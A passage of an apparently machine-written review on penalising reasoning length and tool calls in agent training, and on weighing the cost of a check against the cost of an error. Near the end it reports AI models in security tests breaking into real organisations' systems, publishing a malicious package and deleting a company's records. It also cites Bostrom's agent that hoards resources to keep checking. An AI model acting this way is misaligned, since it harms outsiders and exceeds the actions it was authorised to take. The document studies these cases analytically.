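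In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) identified a different problem while training the model Metis-1.6 Logos. A correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer for that question and 0.5 if it was longer, and a wrong answer earned 0. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, six short and six long. The average reward is 0.56, so the long correct answers score below average and training makes them less likely. Vollmer proved that this happens whenever more than two-thirds of the rollouts are correct. As training continued past that threshold, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 43.9% to 34.3%.

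The reward itself seems more at fault than the subtraction of the group mean, which Vollmer blames, since a reward of 0.5 really is worse than an average of 0.56. The reward deducts half the value of a correct answer for exceeding the median length. Because the median falls as answers get shorter, about half the correct answers are always penalized, however short they become. Vollmer proposes raising any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Other versions of the model were trained with this rule, but Vollmer didn't retrain the one that had declined, so nobody has tested whether the rule would have prevented the decline. In the example with eight correct rollouts, the rule would stop directly discouraging checking but still reinforce the unchecked rollouts, which would make checking less common.

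*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead sets the penalty's strength so that a top-scoring answer of average length doesn't get a negative advantage. According to the paper, this condition can fail when every answer gets the top score. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) addresses the opposite case, where most answers are wrong. For example, if only correct answers are penalized for length, and two of eight are correct with an average length of 5,000 tokens, GRPO in effect compares each correct answer's length with 2/8 × 5,000 = 1,250 tokens. Both answers then look far too long. Comparing correct answers only with each other avoids this problem.

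Finally, some methods penalize parts of the reasoning differently. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* estimates how much each step contributes to the answer. When the length penalty gives a correct rollout a negative advantage, the method shields the rollout's important steps. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the penalty for each stretch of reasoning according to its function. Chang and colleagues penalize only the reasoning that comes after the model has settled on an answer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this later reasoning made up about 40% of the total, and the first complete answer matched the final one 96% of the time.

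### Savings, and losses on hard problems

Chang and colleagues' method shortened that model's output by 52.8% and raised its accuracy by 16.3% on average over five sets of mathematics problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 56.7% and 11.5%. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from finishing within the token limit. In 23% of the cases where the untrained smaller model ran out of its 8,192 tokens, it had already written the right answer but was still reasoning. A model with a generous limit would probably gain less. The method also treats rechecking a finished answer as waste, which is reasonable for practice problems but may not be when a mistake does real harm.

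Vollmer's results show how training a model to be brief can affect its work on harder problems. In one training stage, Logos had length limits that tightened over time. About three-quarters of the tasks were tool calls and formatting exercises that need only a few hundred tokens, and the rest were mathematics. The table compares the released model with a version from this stage.

| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Median tokens before | Median tokens after |
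|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.1 | 84.5 | 1,197 | 243 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.0 | 66.1 | 1,465 | 255 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 56.1 | 54.3 | 5,590 | 1,192 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 52.0 | 43.4 | 13,857 | 2,687 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60.0 | 40.0 | 23,400 | 3,713 |

The model's reasoning became about five or six times shorter on every test. Performance dropped only a little where the reasoning had been longer than necessary, but it dropped a lot where the model had needed the length. The training tasks included no science, so the brevity the model learned on simple exercises carried over to graduate-level science questions. A developer who tests such a model only on everyday tasks would see much shorter reasoning and miss the drop in performance on harder ones.

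DeepSeek's effort setting shows a similar pattern within a single model. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 lifted accuracy on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard maths problems, from 25.3% to 65.6%, while the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. On GPQA Diamond, the same change added only 1.3 points. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it raised the share of tasks solved from 66.0% to 74.2%. Most of the improvement came by an effort of 60 to 80, at less than half the tokens of the highest setting. Unlike Logos, this model can still reason at length when the user raises the effort for a hard problem, but the user has to recognise that the problem is hard.

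### Deciding at each turn of an agent's work

An agent can reason before every action, and it often repeats itself. After planning a purchase, for example, a shopping agent may not need to think again before clicking on the item it chose. Token charges can apply to each turn separately. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a tutoring agent may use 512 thinking tokens per turn without penalty. Beyond that, the reward for the turn shrinks by a factor of

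1 ÷ (1 + ((t − 512)/512)²)

so a turn with 1,024 thinking tokens counts for half. The overall factor weights turns by length, because otherwise the agent could dilute the penalty for one long turn by adding many short ones. A separate budget covers the text the student sees, so the agent can't skip thinking to pay for a longer lecture.

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to skip reasoning at some turns without using a per-token penalty. Their method, RACE, takes a successful run and removes the reasoning from one turn at a time. It then measures how much less likely the model becomes to take the same actions at that turn and every later one. If no action's likelihood falls by more than a set threshold, the reasoning stays out. The agent first learns from these shortened runs. Reinforcement learning then stops reinforcing the removable reasoning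 and teaches the agent to act without reasoning at those turns.

They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

| Benchmark | Success, ordinary training (%) | Success, RACE (%) | Reasoning tokens per run, ordinary training | Reasoning tokens per run, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 74.6 | 73.3 | 2,073 | 1,403 |
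| WebShop (online shopping) | 52.0 | 53.4 | 2,702 | 535 |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 65.3 | 65.1 | 3,545 | 1,900 |
| DeepSearch (searching for answers) | 35.8 | 35.0 | 2,163 | 822 |

In ScienceWorld, reinforcement learning led the agent to reason less often but at greater length. The share of turns without reasoning rose from 37% to 70%, while the average length of the remaining reasoning rose from 132 to 273 tokens. In DeepSearch, the agent skipped reasoning at only 6% of turns and saved tokens mainly by writing less each time. AdaptThink, trained on the same model, outperformed RACE on AppWorld, solving 68.7% of tasks, but used more tokens.

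RACE's test resembles the principle that a computation has value only if it could change what the agent does. But it uses only successful runs. If an agent rereads its plan and finds nothing wrong, removing that step hardly affects the next action, so the step looks useless. In another run, the same rereading might have caught a mistake. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how often their agents lost a useful check this way, although judging by the success rates, it doesn't seem to have been common on these benchmarks.

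Token counts also don't distinguish work that delays the user from work that happens in parallel. When DeepSeek trains several agents to work as a team, it estimates how long each step takes, including calls to outside tools. It then bases the penalty on the length of the longest chain of steps that had to happen one after another. An extra check by one agent adds nothing to the penalty if another agent is still busy with something that takes longer.

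## Training agents to pay for tool calls

On a long task, most of an agent's computation goes into reading tool results. Ye and colleagues counted tokens for Qwen3.5-9B on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many steps of searching, reading and calculating. On average, the model wrote about 1,900 tokens per question and its tools returned 13,100. Because the model processes each result again on every later turn, the total input came to 104,400 tokens.

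A tool call can also supply information that reasoning can't, such as yesterday's exchange rate or the result of a test. If a charge leads the agent to skip the call, more reasoning won't replace that information. Some calls also take actions, such as sending a message, deleting a file or placing an order, and a flat price per call charges the same for a deletion as for a search. Most training experiments so far use search engines and programs that run code in isolation. They measure how much agents save and how much accuracy they lose, but not the damage a wrong action can do.

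### How many calls are unnecessary?

Zeng and colleagues found that models made an average of 0.93 tool calls per question on questions that needed none. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on questions it answered correctly from memory more than 80% of the time. Tool access also lowered accuracy on questions the models could answer from memory, by 3.29% to 14.48%. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average, but made models 12.8% less accurate at declining questions that have no answer. Models often searched repeatedly for answers that didn't exist.

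Models may already contain the information needed to decide when to call a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a task needs a tool. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier ranks them correctly more than 90% of the time. The models still called tools indiscriminately, so part of the problem seems to be that they don't use this information.

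Ye and colleagues also examined 221 GAIA runs by Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B. A judge model marked every call that the agent could have deleted, or merged with a neighbouring call, without breaking the chain of evidence for its answer. It marked 68.0% of all calls, and 82.8% of the runs had at least one marked call. The table shows the faults it found in those runs, and one run can have several.

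| Fault | Runs with this fault (%) | Wrong answers in those runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned nothing new | 90.7 | 42.2 |
| Repeats of an earlier call | 63.4 | 68.1 |
| Clues that the agent didn't follow up | 41.5 | 73.7 |

Calls that returned nothing new include "over-verification", in which the agent reconfirms a fact after it has enough information to finish. Like RACE's test for removable reasoning, this definition of waste relies on hindsight. In the earlier example of a patch with a 60% chance of working, a perfect check raised the expected reward by 0.2. The check would confirm the patch in 60% of runs, and the judge could mark the check as removable in all of those runs. The share of calls that weren't worth making is therefore probably lower than 68.0%.

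### Measuring against the shortest successful run

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, proposed a method called OTC-PO that many later designs use as a point of comparison. It assumes that each question has a smallest number of calls with which a given model can answer it. The method estimates this number, n, as the fewest calls in any correct rollout for the question. A rollout with m calls then earns

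reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × s

where s = sin(πm/(m + n)) if n is above 0, and s = cos(πm/(2m + c)) if n is 0. The constant c controls how fast the reward falls, and Wang and colleagues set it to 4 for search. If the shortest successful rollout made one call, a correct rollout earns 1 with one call, 0.87 with two and 0.59 with four. If some rollout succeeded without any calls, two calls earn 0.71 and four earn 0.50. Wang and colleagues multiply the two terms because adding them led the model to collect reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

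On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, this training cut Qwen2.5-7B's tool calls from 1.70 to 0.99 per question, and accuracy rose from 39.9% to 44.4%. Another version of the method always uses the cosine formula and works with PPO, a training algorithm that doesn't compare rollouts for the same question. This version cut the same model's calls by 68.3% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. Other researchers report in *AdaTIR* (2026) that OTC-PO also lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by as much as 14.2% when the limit was one call per question.

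The estimate of n can also be misleadingly low. If one rollout guesses the right answer without searching, n drops to 0 and every rollout that searched gets a lower reward, even if searching was sensible. Wang and colleagues keep the lowest count from earlier passes through the data, so one lucky guess can reduce the reward for searching on that question for the rest of training.

### Conditional prices and Pareto ranking

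To guard against lucky guesses, *Translate-R1* (2026) penalizes a model for calling a translation tool only when at least K of the N rollouts without the tool are correct. Suppose a model can't read a question and guesses among four options. The chance that at least one of eight guesses is right is 90%, but the chance that at least four are right is only 11%. Requiring four correct answers therefore prevents most cases in which lucky guesses make the tool look unnecessary.

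An agent that always uses its tools gives no evidence about whether it needs them. *Learning When Not to Act* therefore blocks tools in at least 2 of the 16 rollouts for each question. It also makes the penalty depend on difficulty, by multiplying the reward by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)

where d is the share of rollouts that failed, β sets the strength of the penalty, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in a correct rollout. Suppose a rollout's extra calls would halve its reward on a question that every rollout answers correctly. The factor is then 0.56 if 14 of the 16 rollouts are correct, but 0.94 if only 2 are. On four sets of questions that require search, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 2.08 calls per question, compared with 2.87 under ordinary GRPO, and its average answer score was 51.6 instead of 46.8. The method also changes how much the model learns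 from individual tokens, so the new penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

A developer can also exempt some calls from the penalty. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a penalty that starts only when the agent exceeds the number of calls in a reference solution by more than a set margin. With a margin of one half, an agent can make six calls without penalty on a task that needs four, which leaves two for checks. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) instead penalizes redundant and irrelevant calls individually. If a tool fails to return evidence that the agent still needs, the agent can still gain reward by trying again.

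Other designs try to keep the incentive to make fewer calls from competing with accuracy. If a reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.1 per call, a correct answer with ten calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with none. *Act Wisely* (2026) avoids this by calculating two separate training signals, one for accuracy across all rollouts and one for efficiency among the correct ones. *SlimSearcher* (2026) likewise scores efficiency only after checking correctness, and it weights calls differently for different kinds of tool. A developer could use such weights to penalize risky tools more heavily, although the penalty would discourage careful and careless uses equally.

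*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranks rollouts on accuracy and efficiency instead of adding the two scores. One rollout dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Rollouts that nothing dominates get the top rank, those that only top-ranked rollouts dominate get the next, and so on. Training reinforces higher-ranked rollouts more. Suppose one rollout is right with one tool call, another is right with three, and a third is wrong with one. The first dominates the other two, but neither of those dominates the other, so they share a rank. Which of the two training favours then depends on the weights given to accuracy and efficiency, and a large enough weight on efficiency favours the wrong answer.

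With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for efficiency, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 80.0% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, with 0.9 calls per problem. OTC-PO solved 74.0% with 1.3 calls. When Li and colleagues raised the weight on efficiency to 0.8, the model made 0.6 calls per problem, but its accuracy fell to 71.5%. Even with ranking, the developer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fewer calls.

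### A budget fixed before training

All the methods that compare a rollout with the cheapest successful one have a standard that tightens as the agent improves. For CARE-PO, Ye and colleagues fixed the standard in advance. They began with recorded runs that had solved each training task in 7 to 12 calls. A judge model reduced each run to its essential steps and listed the evidence the agent has to find, and a second prompt checked that the shorter version was achievable. The number of essential steps, from 3 to 5, became the task's reference budget, B. The reward is

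reward = V × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))]

u = calls ÷ B + (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found. V is 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.3 times the coverage for a wrong one, so a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve, keeps the factor in square brackets between 0.5 and 1.5. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice. The penalty for calls depends on γ, which is 1.5 if the prompt has a "low" effort tag and about 0.67 if it has a "high" one. Near the budget, another call therefore reduces the reward 2.25 times as much under "low" as under "high".

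Suppose B is 4 and the agent has found all the evidence in four calls. If it answers now, a correct answer earns 1 under either tag. If it first makes a fifth call to check the answer, a correct answer earns 0.82 under "low" and 0.92 under "high". If the unchecked answer has an 80% chance of being right, the check increases the expected reward only if it raises that chance above 97% under "low" or 87% under "high". The partial credit for wrong answers raises both thresholds further.

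The coverage term encourages the agent to look for evidence. An agent that guesses correctly without any calls has a coverage of 0, so u and the reward are both 1. If it had found all the evidence in two calls, it would have earned 1.32 under "low". OTC-PO, by contrast, would give the guess the higher reward. But finding the same evidence a second time doesn't increase coverage, so neither method rewards rechecking unless it corrects the answer.

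### How agents stop calling tools altogether

An agent that is penalised for each tool call can avoid the penalty by never making one. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives a condition under which the reward favours this. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses η and each call loses k, a call increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than k/(1 + η). With k at 0.1 and no deduction for wrong answers, that threshold is 10 percentage points. An agent that is still learning to use a tool may gain less than that from a call, so training can eliminate the calls before the agent learns to benefit from them.

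Once an agent has stopped calling tools, none of its rollouts can show what a call would have gained. The training algorithm can also prevent a recovery, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that up to 80% of prompts gave no training signal for this reason, even without a penalty for tool calls.

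For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with their own implementation of OTC-PO, and after 300 training steps it made only 0.01 tool calls per rollout. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks fell. The 4B and 9B models didn't collapse under OTC-PO. No model collapsed with CARE-PO, and the 27B model settled at about three calls per rollout in the longer run.

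As a second safeguard besides the coverage term, CARE-PO adds the recorded successful run to each group of eight rollouts. If all eight make no calls and fail, each earns 0 and GRPO has nothing to compare. With the recorded run included, each failure gets an advantage of −0.35 and the recorded run gets 2.83, so training favours using tools again. When the agent's own rollouts do better than the recorded run, CARE-PO ignores the recorded run's negative advantage, so training doesn't discourage that run's actions.

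It isn't clear which safeguard matters more. In one experiment with the 9B model, Ye and colleagues removed the coverage term, and calls rose slightly, from 3.42 to 4.00 per question. They don't report testing the method without the recorded runs, or testing either safeguard alone on the 27B model. Tool use can also collapse when there is no penalty for calls. In *ParaVT* (2026), an agent that analyses video went from 2.5 tool calls per rollout to none within seven steps of GRPO training without one.

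### Results by model size

The table shows average results on 165 GAIA questions over three runs. For the 27B model, Ye and colleagues tested a version of OTC-PO saved before the collapse.

| Training | 4B success (%) | 4B calls | 9B success (%) | 9B calls | 27B success (%) | 27B calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 8.27 | 40.2 | 8.26 | 51.3 | 10.66 |
| OTC-PO | 28.1 | 4.14 | 40.6 | 5.01 | 52.1 | 5.57 |
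| CARE-PO, low | 31.9 | 5.01 | 39.8 | 3.42 | 57.4 | 5.20 |
| CARE-PO, high | 31.9 | 7.60 | 43.8 | 4.44 | 54.7 | 6.12 |

More than half of the reduction in calls under "low" came from runs that would otherwise have reached the limit of 20 calls. Without training, the 9B model reached that limit in 15.6% of its runs, and nearly all of those ended in a wrong answer. After training, it reached the limit in only 1.4% of runs under "low". The judge model classified 58% of the calls that training removed as repeats and 20% as returning nothing new, but it classified 21% as necessary.

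The loss of necessary calls may explain the results on four other sets of questions, most of which require the agent to combine just two facts. The 27B model's success rate didn't change significantly under either tag, and the 4B model's didn't fall significantly. The 9B model did worse on all four sets under both tags. Its success rate on 2Wiki, one of the four, fell from 75.8% to 63.2% under "low" and 70.4% under "high". Under "low" it made 23% as many calls as before on these questions, compared with 35% for the 27B model and 48% for the 4B model. Ye and colleagues point out that such short questions leave few redundant calls to remove.

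Prompting without training worked poorly. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt, the untrained 9B model made slightly more calls, 8.50 per question, and its success rate fell to 35.4%. Adding the "low" tag reduced its calls only to 7.01, and its success rate fell to 37.0%. The trained model responded to the tags much more strongly. On one GAIA question about a clinical trial, the untrained 27B model made 15 calls, the trained one made 3 under "low" and 7 under "high", and all three answers were right. The four calls that "high" added back were all checks.

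These experiments used one family of models, and the questions had short answers that a program could grade. CARE-PO also needs a successful recorded run for every training task, which may be hard to get for the difficult tasks where an agent most needs its tools.

### When a search means "I don't know"

Penalizing searches during training can also reveal which questions a model can answer without them. In *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions, multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a factor that fell with the number of searches. They then removed the search engine and counted any attempt to search as declining to answer. The training didn't require labels for which questions the model could answer without searching.

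A larger penalty for searching makes the model guess more often, because it has to be less sure of its own answer before a search is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and searching leads to the right answer 60% of the time but halves the reward. Searching is then worth 0.3 on average, so the model should answer from memory whenever its chance of being right is above 30%. If searching takes only a fifth off the reward, this threshold rises to 48%.

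Gul and colleagues compared three penalties for searching. The most lenient was the OTC-PO formula. The second halved the reward for each search beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout. The strictest gave no reward to a rollout that searched if another had answered correctly without searching. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, including those for a model trained directly to decline questions it couldn't answer. The last two columns cover questions that the original model always got wrong and questions it always got right.

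| Training | Accuracy with search (%) | Searches per question | Declined, always wrong (%) | Declined, always right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient price | 59.8 | 1.00 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Halving price | 54.4 | 0.65 | 85.6 | 22.9 |
| Strict price | 56.4 | 0.64 | 85.4 | 19.3 |
| Direct training to decline | – | – | 84.5 | 12.9 |

Under the lenient price, the model searched once for nearly every question, so its searches couldn't be used to tell what it knew. Under the strict price, it answered 36% of questions from memory, and those answers were about as accurate as the ones it searched for. Direct training was better at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but the researchers first had to find out which ones it could answer. Gul and colleagues' model can also search for answers it doesn't know when a search engine is available.

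The stricter prices worked reliably only after a preparatory stage, in which Gul and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples with zero to two searches each. The number of searches was random, regardless of what the model knew, and about 35% of the examples had wrong answers, but they gave the model varied behaviour for reinforcement learning to compare. Without this stage, the strict price led the model to stop searching on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and its accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 53.3% when the stage was included.

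The opposite failure occurred when Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer. Within about 20 training steps, every version of the model learned to ask for help on every question. Each would have received more reward by answering the questions it knew, but asking every time was an easy strategy to find and always brought some reward early in training. Agents that can [ask a person] may have a similar problem if the person is nearly always right.

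Reading a search as "I don't know" also assumes that the model doesn't search to check answers it already has. If a search halves the reward and a model is 80% sure of an answer, its expected reward is 0.8 for answering immediately but at most 0.5 for searching first, even if the search would correct any mistake.

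## Weighing the cost of a check against the cost of an error

Whether a model should search before answering depends on both the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward it gives up by searching. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a search deducts 0.5, and the model is 80% sure of its answer. If a wrong answer earns nothing, answering immediately is worth 0.8 on average, which is more than the 0.5 left after a search that settles the question. If a wrong answer loses 10, answering immediately is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, so the search is better.

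Let p be the probability that a planned action is wrong, and L the loss if the agent goes ahead with it anyway. A check catches a share d of errors and has a cost of c. An agent that acts without checking loses pL on average. An agent that checks first loses p(1 − d)L through the errors that slip past, plus c. Checking therefore pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose the coding agent's patch has a 2% chance of being wrong, the tests catch 90% of errors, and running them subtracts 0.03 from the reward. If a wrong patch loses only the task reward of 1, running the tests saves an expected 0.02 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.018, so the agent should skip them. If the patch goes into a live billing system where a mistake loses 1,000, running them saves an expected 18, which is 600 times the 0.03 subtracted for running them. The tests are worth running when a wrong patch would lose more than 0.03 ÷ 0.018, or about 1.67.

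The share d should include only errors that the agent goes on to fix, because a warning it ignores gains nothing. False alarms add to the cost of checking. If the tests reject 5% of good patches and each false rejection loses 1, the added cost is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. That doesn't change the decision when L is 1,000. When L is 3, the gain is only 0.054, and including false alarms makes the check cost more than it gains.

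The condition also helps to choose between checks. For example, a quick check might cost 0.03 and catch half of all errors, while a thorough one costs 1 and catches 90%. The quick check is better if L is 50 but worse if L is 1,000. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) proposes a method that learns which of several verifiers to use for each answer. The method is meant to keep costs low while limiting both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. It doesn't simply pick the cheapest verifier, which may be inaccurate on some answers.

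### When the agent can decline

So far the agent has had to act, whether or not it checks first. If it can also decline, a larger loss doesn't always make a check more valuable. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has remembered a shipping address for sixty days with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent may reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and decline to send it if it can't.

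They prove that, under suitable conditions, as the possible loss rises, the agent should switch from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check. Suppose the address has a 28% chance of being wrong, a check is right 90% of the time and costs $1, and declining loses $10. The agent should ship unchecked if a wrong delivery would lose less than about $17, and check if it would lose between $17 and about $206. Above that, it should decline immediately, because a 4% chance of error remains even after a check confirms the address, and 4% of a large enough loss is more than the $10 lost by declining. A perfectly reliable check at the same price would be worth running however large the loss.

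### Training on the wrong loss

A developer may train the agent on practice tasks where a wrong patch loses only the reward of 1 and each test run subtracts 0.03. The agent does best on these tasks by submitting without testing. A company then uses it on a billing system where a wrong patch loses 1,000. If nothing in the agent's input reveals the change, it will keep submitting without testing, saving 0.03 but losing 18 on average for each test it skips.

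Without a price, the understated loss would matter much less. The tests would raise the expected training reward by 0.018, so the agent would have reason to run them whether a mistake loses 1 or 1,000. Once the developer adds a price, the right habit depends on the ratio of loss to price. Even a price that matches the computing bill can produce the wrong habit if the reward leaves out most of the harm from a mistake.

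Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, measured a similar mismatch in when a model says "I don't know". They trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, using a different λ for each copy. A well-calibrated model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 91% when λ is 10.

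The copy trained with no penalty scored 0.837 when errors carried no penalty. When its answers were rescored with a penalty of 20, it got −2.36, far below the 0 it would have scored by never answering. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 on the same scale. Each copy tended to do best at penalties close to its own, so no single copy suited every level of risk. The experiment supports the argument about mismatched losses, but it doesn't measure how much checking an agent would skip, because the puzzles included no tool for checking answers.

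### An agent that never stops checking

If an agent loses nothing by checking its work, it may have no reason to stop. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. Another inspection would make success slightly more likely, so the agent inspects them again if it has nothing better to do. It may also acquire more and more resources for further tests. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's later book, classifies this as "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI diverts most resources to serving its goal, to humanity's detriment.

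A price changes this, as the condition for checking shows. If each check independently catches 90% of the remaining errors (d = 0.9), the gain from check n is p × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ × d × L. With a loss of L = 1,000, the gains are as follows.

| Check | Gain | Chance of an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 1 in 500 |
| Second | 1.8 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Third | 0.18 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Fourth | 0.018 | 1 in 500,000 |

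The gain from another check never reaches zero, so an agent that puts no price on checking never has a reason to stop. With a price of 0.03, it stops after the third check. The price needn't be accurate, since anything between 0.018 and 0.18 leads to the same three checks. Even a price a million times smaller would end the checking after nine. But if the agent treats the loss as 1 instead of 1,000, it won't run even the first check at a price of 0.03. A very small price is enough to prevent endless checking, so a developer who sets a much larger one needs some other reason for it.

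The LessWrong discussion also considers telling the agent to stop once its probability of success passes some threshold. One commenter objects that an agent able to rewrite itself might remove this rule, because further checking would serve its goal better. Another suggests penalizing resource use, including by any agents working on its behalf, since otherwise it could avoid the penalty by delegating the checks. *Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons and goals that take little to achieve, both of which make building up resources less useful.

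Bostrom's argument is about an agent whose only goal is to maximise the probability of success. Today's language-model agents work under token limits and follow habits learned in training, so the argument doesn't predict that they will keep checking forever.

### When a second check finds nothing new

The gains in the table fall by a factor of ten each time because each check catches 90% of whatever the earlier ones missed. But a repeated check often misses the same errors as before. Suppose the billing tests miss 10% of errors because they include no customer on an old contract. A second run on the same patch will miss those errors too, so it gains nothing instead of 1.8.

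An agent that wrongly assumes the runs are independent also becomes overconfident. After three passing runs, it puts the chance of an error at 1 in 50,000, when the true chance is still about 1 in 500. It estimates the expected loss at 0.02, when the true figure is about 2. It may therefore skip a different check, such as working out one old contract by hand, that would remove most of the remaining risk.

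*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) gives evidence that multiple checks can miss the same errors. For every agent it studied, the most common error was omitting a change that the task required. Checking each change before the agent makes it can't easily reveal an omission, because there is no proposed change to check. In 53.1% of the failures of a method called ACCORD, none of the checks covered the application containing the fault. The figure was 11.3% for the paper's own method, BlackSwan, which writes down ways an action could be wrong before looking for evidence.

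BlackSwan also looked up more information the agent hadn't already seen, making 0.76 new reads per verification on completed tasks, compared with 0.33 for ACCORD. A flat penalty per tool call would discourage those new reads as much as rereading a page the agent had just seen. A developer who wants independent checks would do better to penalize repeats more heavily, as Ye and colleagues did.

The timing of checks also matters in a long task. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a chain of steps in which an undetected error carries through to the end. If each of 100 steps has a 2% chance of error, the chain succeeds only 13% of the time without checks. Suppose a perfect check takes as much computation as one step, and the agent returns to its last verified state and tries again whenever a check finds an error. By the paper's formula, checking after every step takes as much computation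 as about 204 steps on average. Checking after every fifth step takes only about 133, although the agent sometimes has to redo five steps.

This saving depends on being able to undo earlier steps. If the third step sends an email or deletes a file, a check after the fifth comes too late. An agent should therefore check before an irreversible step, even if the next regular check is scheduled for later. The formula also assumes that each new attempt is independent of the last, but an agent that misunderstood the task may make the same mistake every time.

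### Who pays for the check and who pays for the error

The condition does not specify whose losses L includes. During training, the developer pays for every token and tool call, and a wrong patch harms nobody. Once the agent is in use, a developer who charges a flat fee still pays for each extra check, but one who charges by the token may earn more from a thorough agent. An error can harm the developer, the customer or third parties.

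Suppose a wrong patch costs the developer 1 in lost business, the company using the agent 100, and the people that company bills 1,000 in total. With p × d equal to 0.018, the tests are worth 0.018 to the developer, 1.8 to the company and 18 to the people billed. If the tests cost 0.03, a developer who counts only its own loss will train the agent to skip them. The people billed have the most to lose but no say in the price. Economists call losses that fall on outsiders externalities.

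Some recent accidents show that such losses can extend to outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. The models had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

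No evidence links these cases to a price on computation. Anthropic attributes them to recklessness and biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and found no single root cause in training. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so the models don't appear to have cut their work short to save tokens.

The cases illustrate the difference between omitting a check and misreading its result. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and almost never questioned this. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, so a check might well have changed what it did. An internal research model, by contrast, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It eventually realised its mistake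 and stopped. But while it was interpreting most of the evidence as a reason to continue, its checks could catch only a small share of its errors, and a lower price on checking wouldn't have changed that.

### Telling the agent what is at stake

The simplest remedy for an understated loss is to tell the agent how large the loss from a mistake would be. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 tasks have a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 1,000. An agent that can't tell them apart does best by testing every patch, which gains about 36 at a total cost of 30. An agent that knows each task's loss tests only the patch with a loss of 1,000, which gains about 18 at a cost of 0.03. Its net gain is therefore about 18, three times the first agent's 6.

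Language models have been poor at using information about the cost of an error. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and that they could decline to answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

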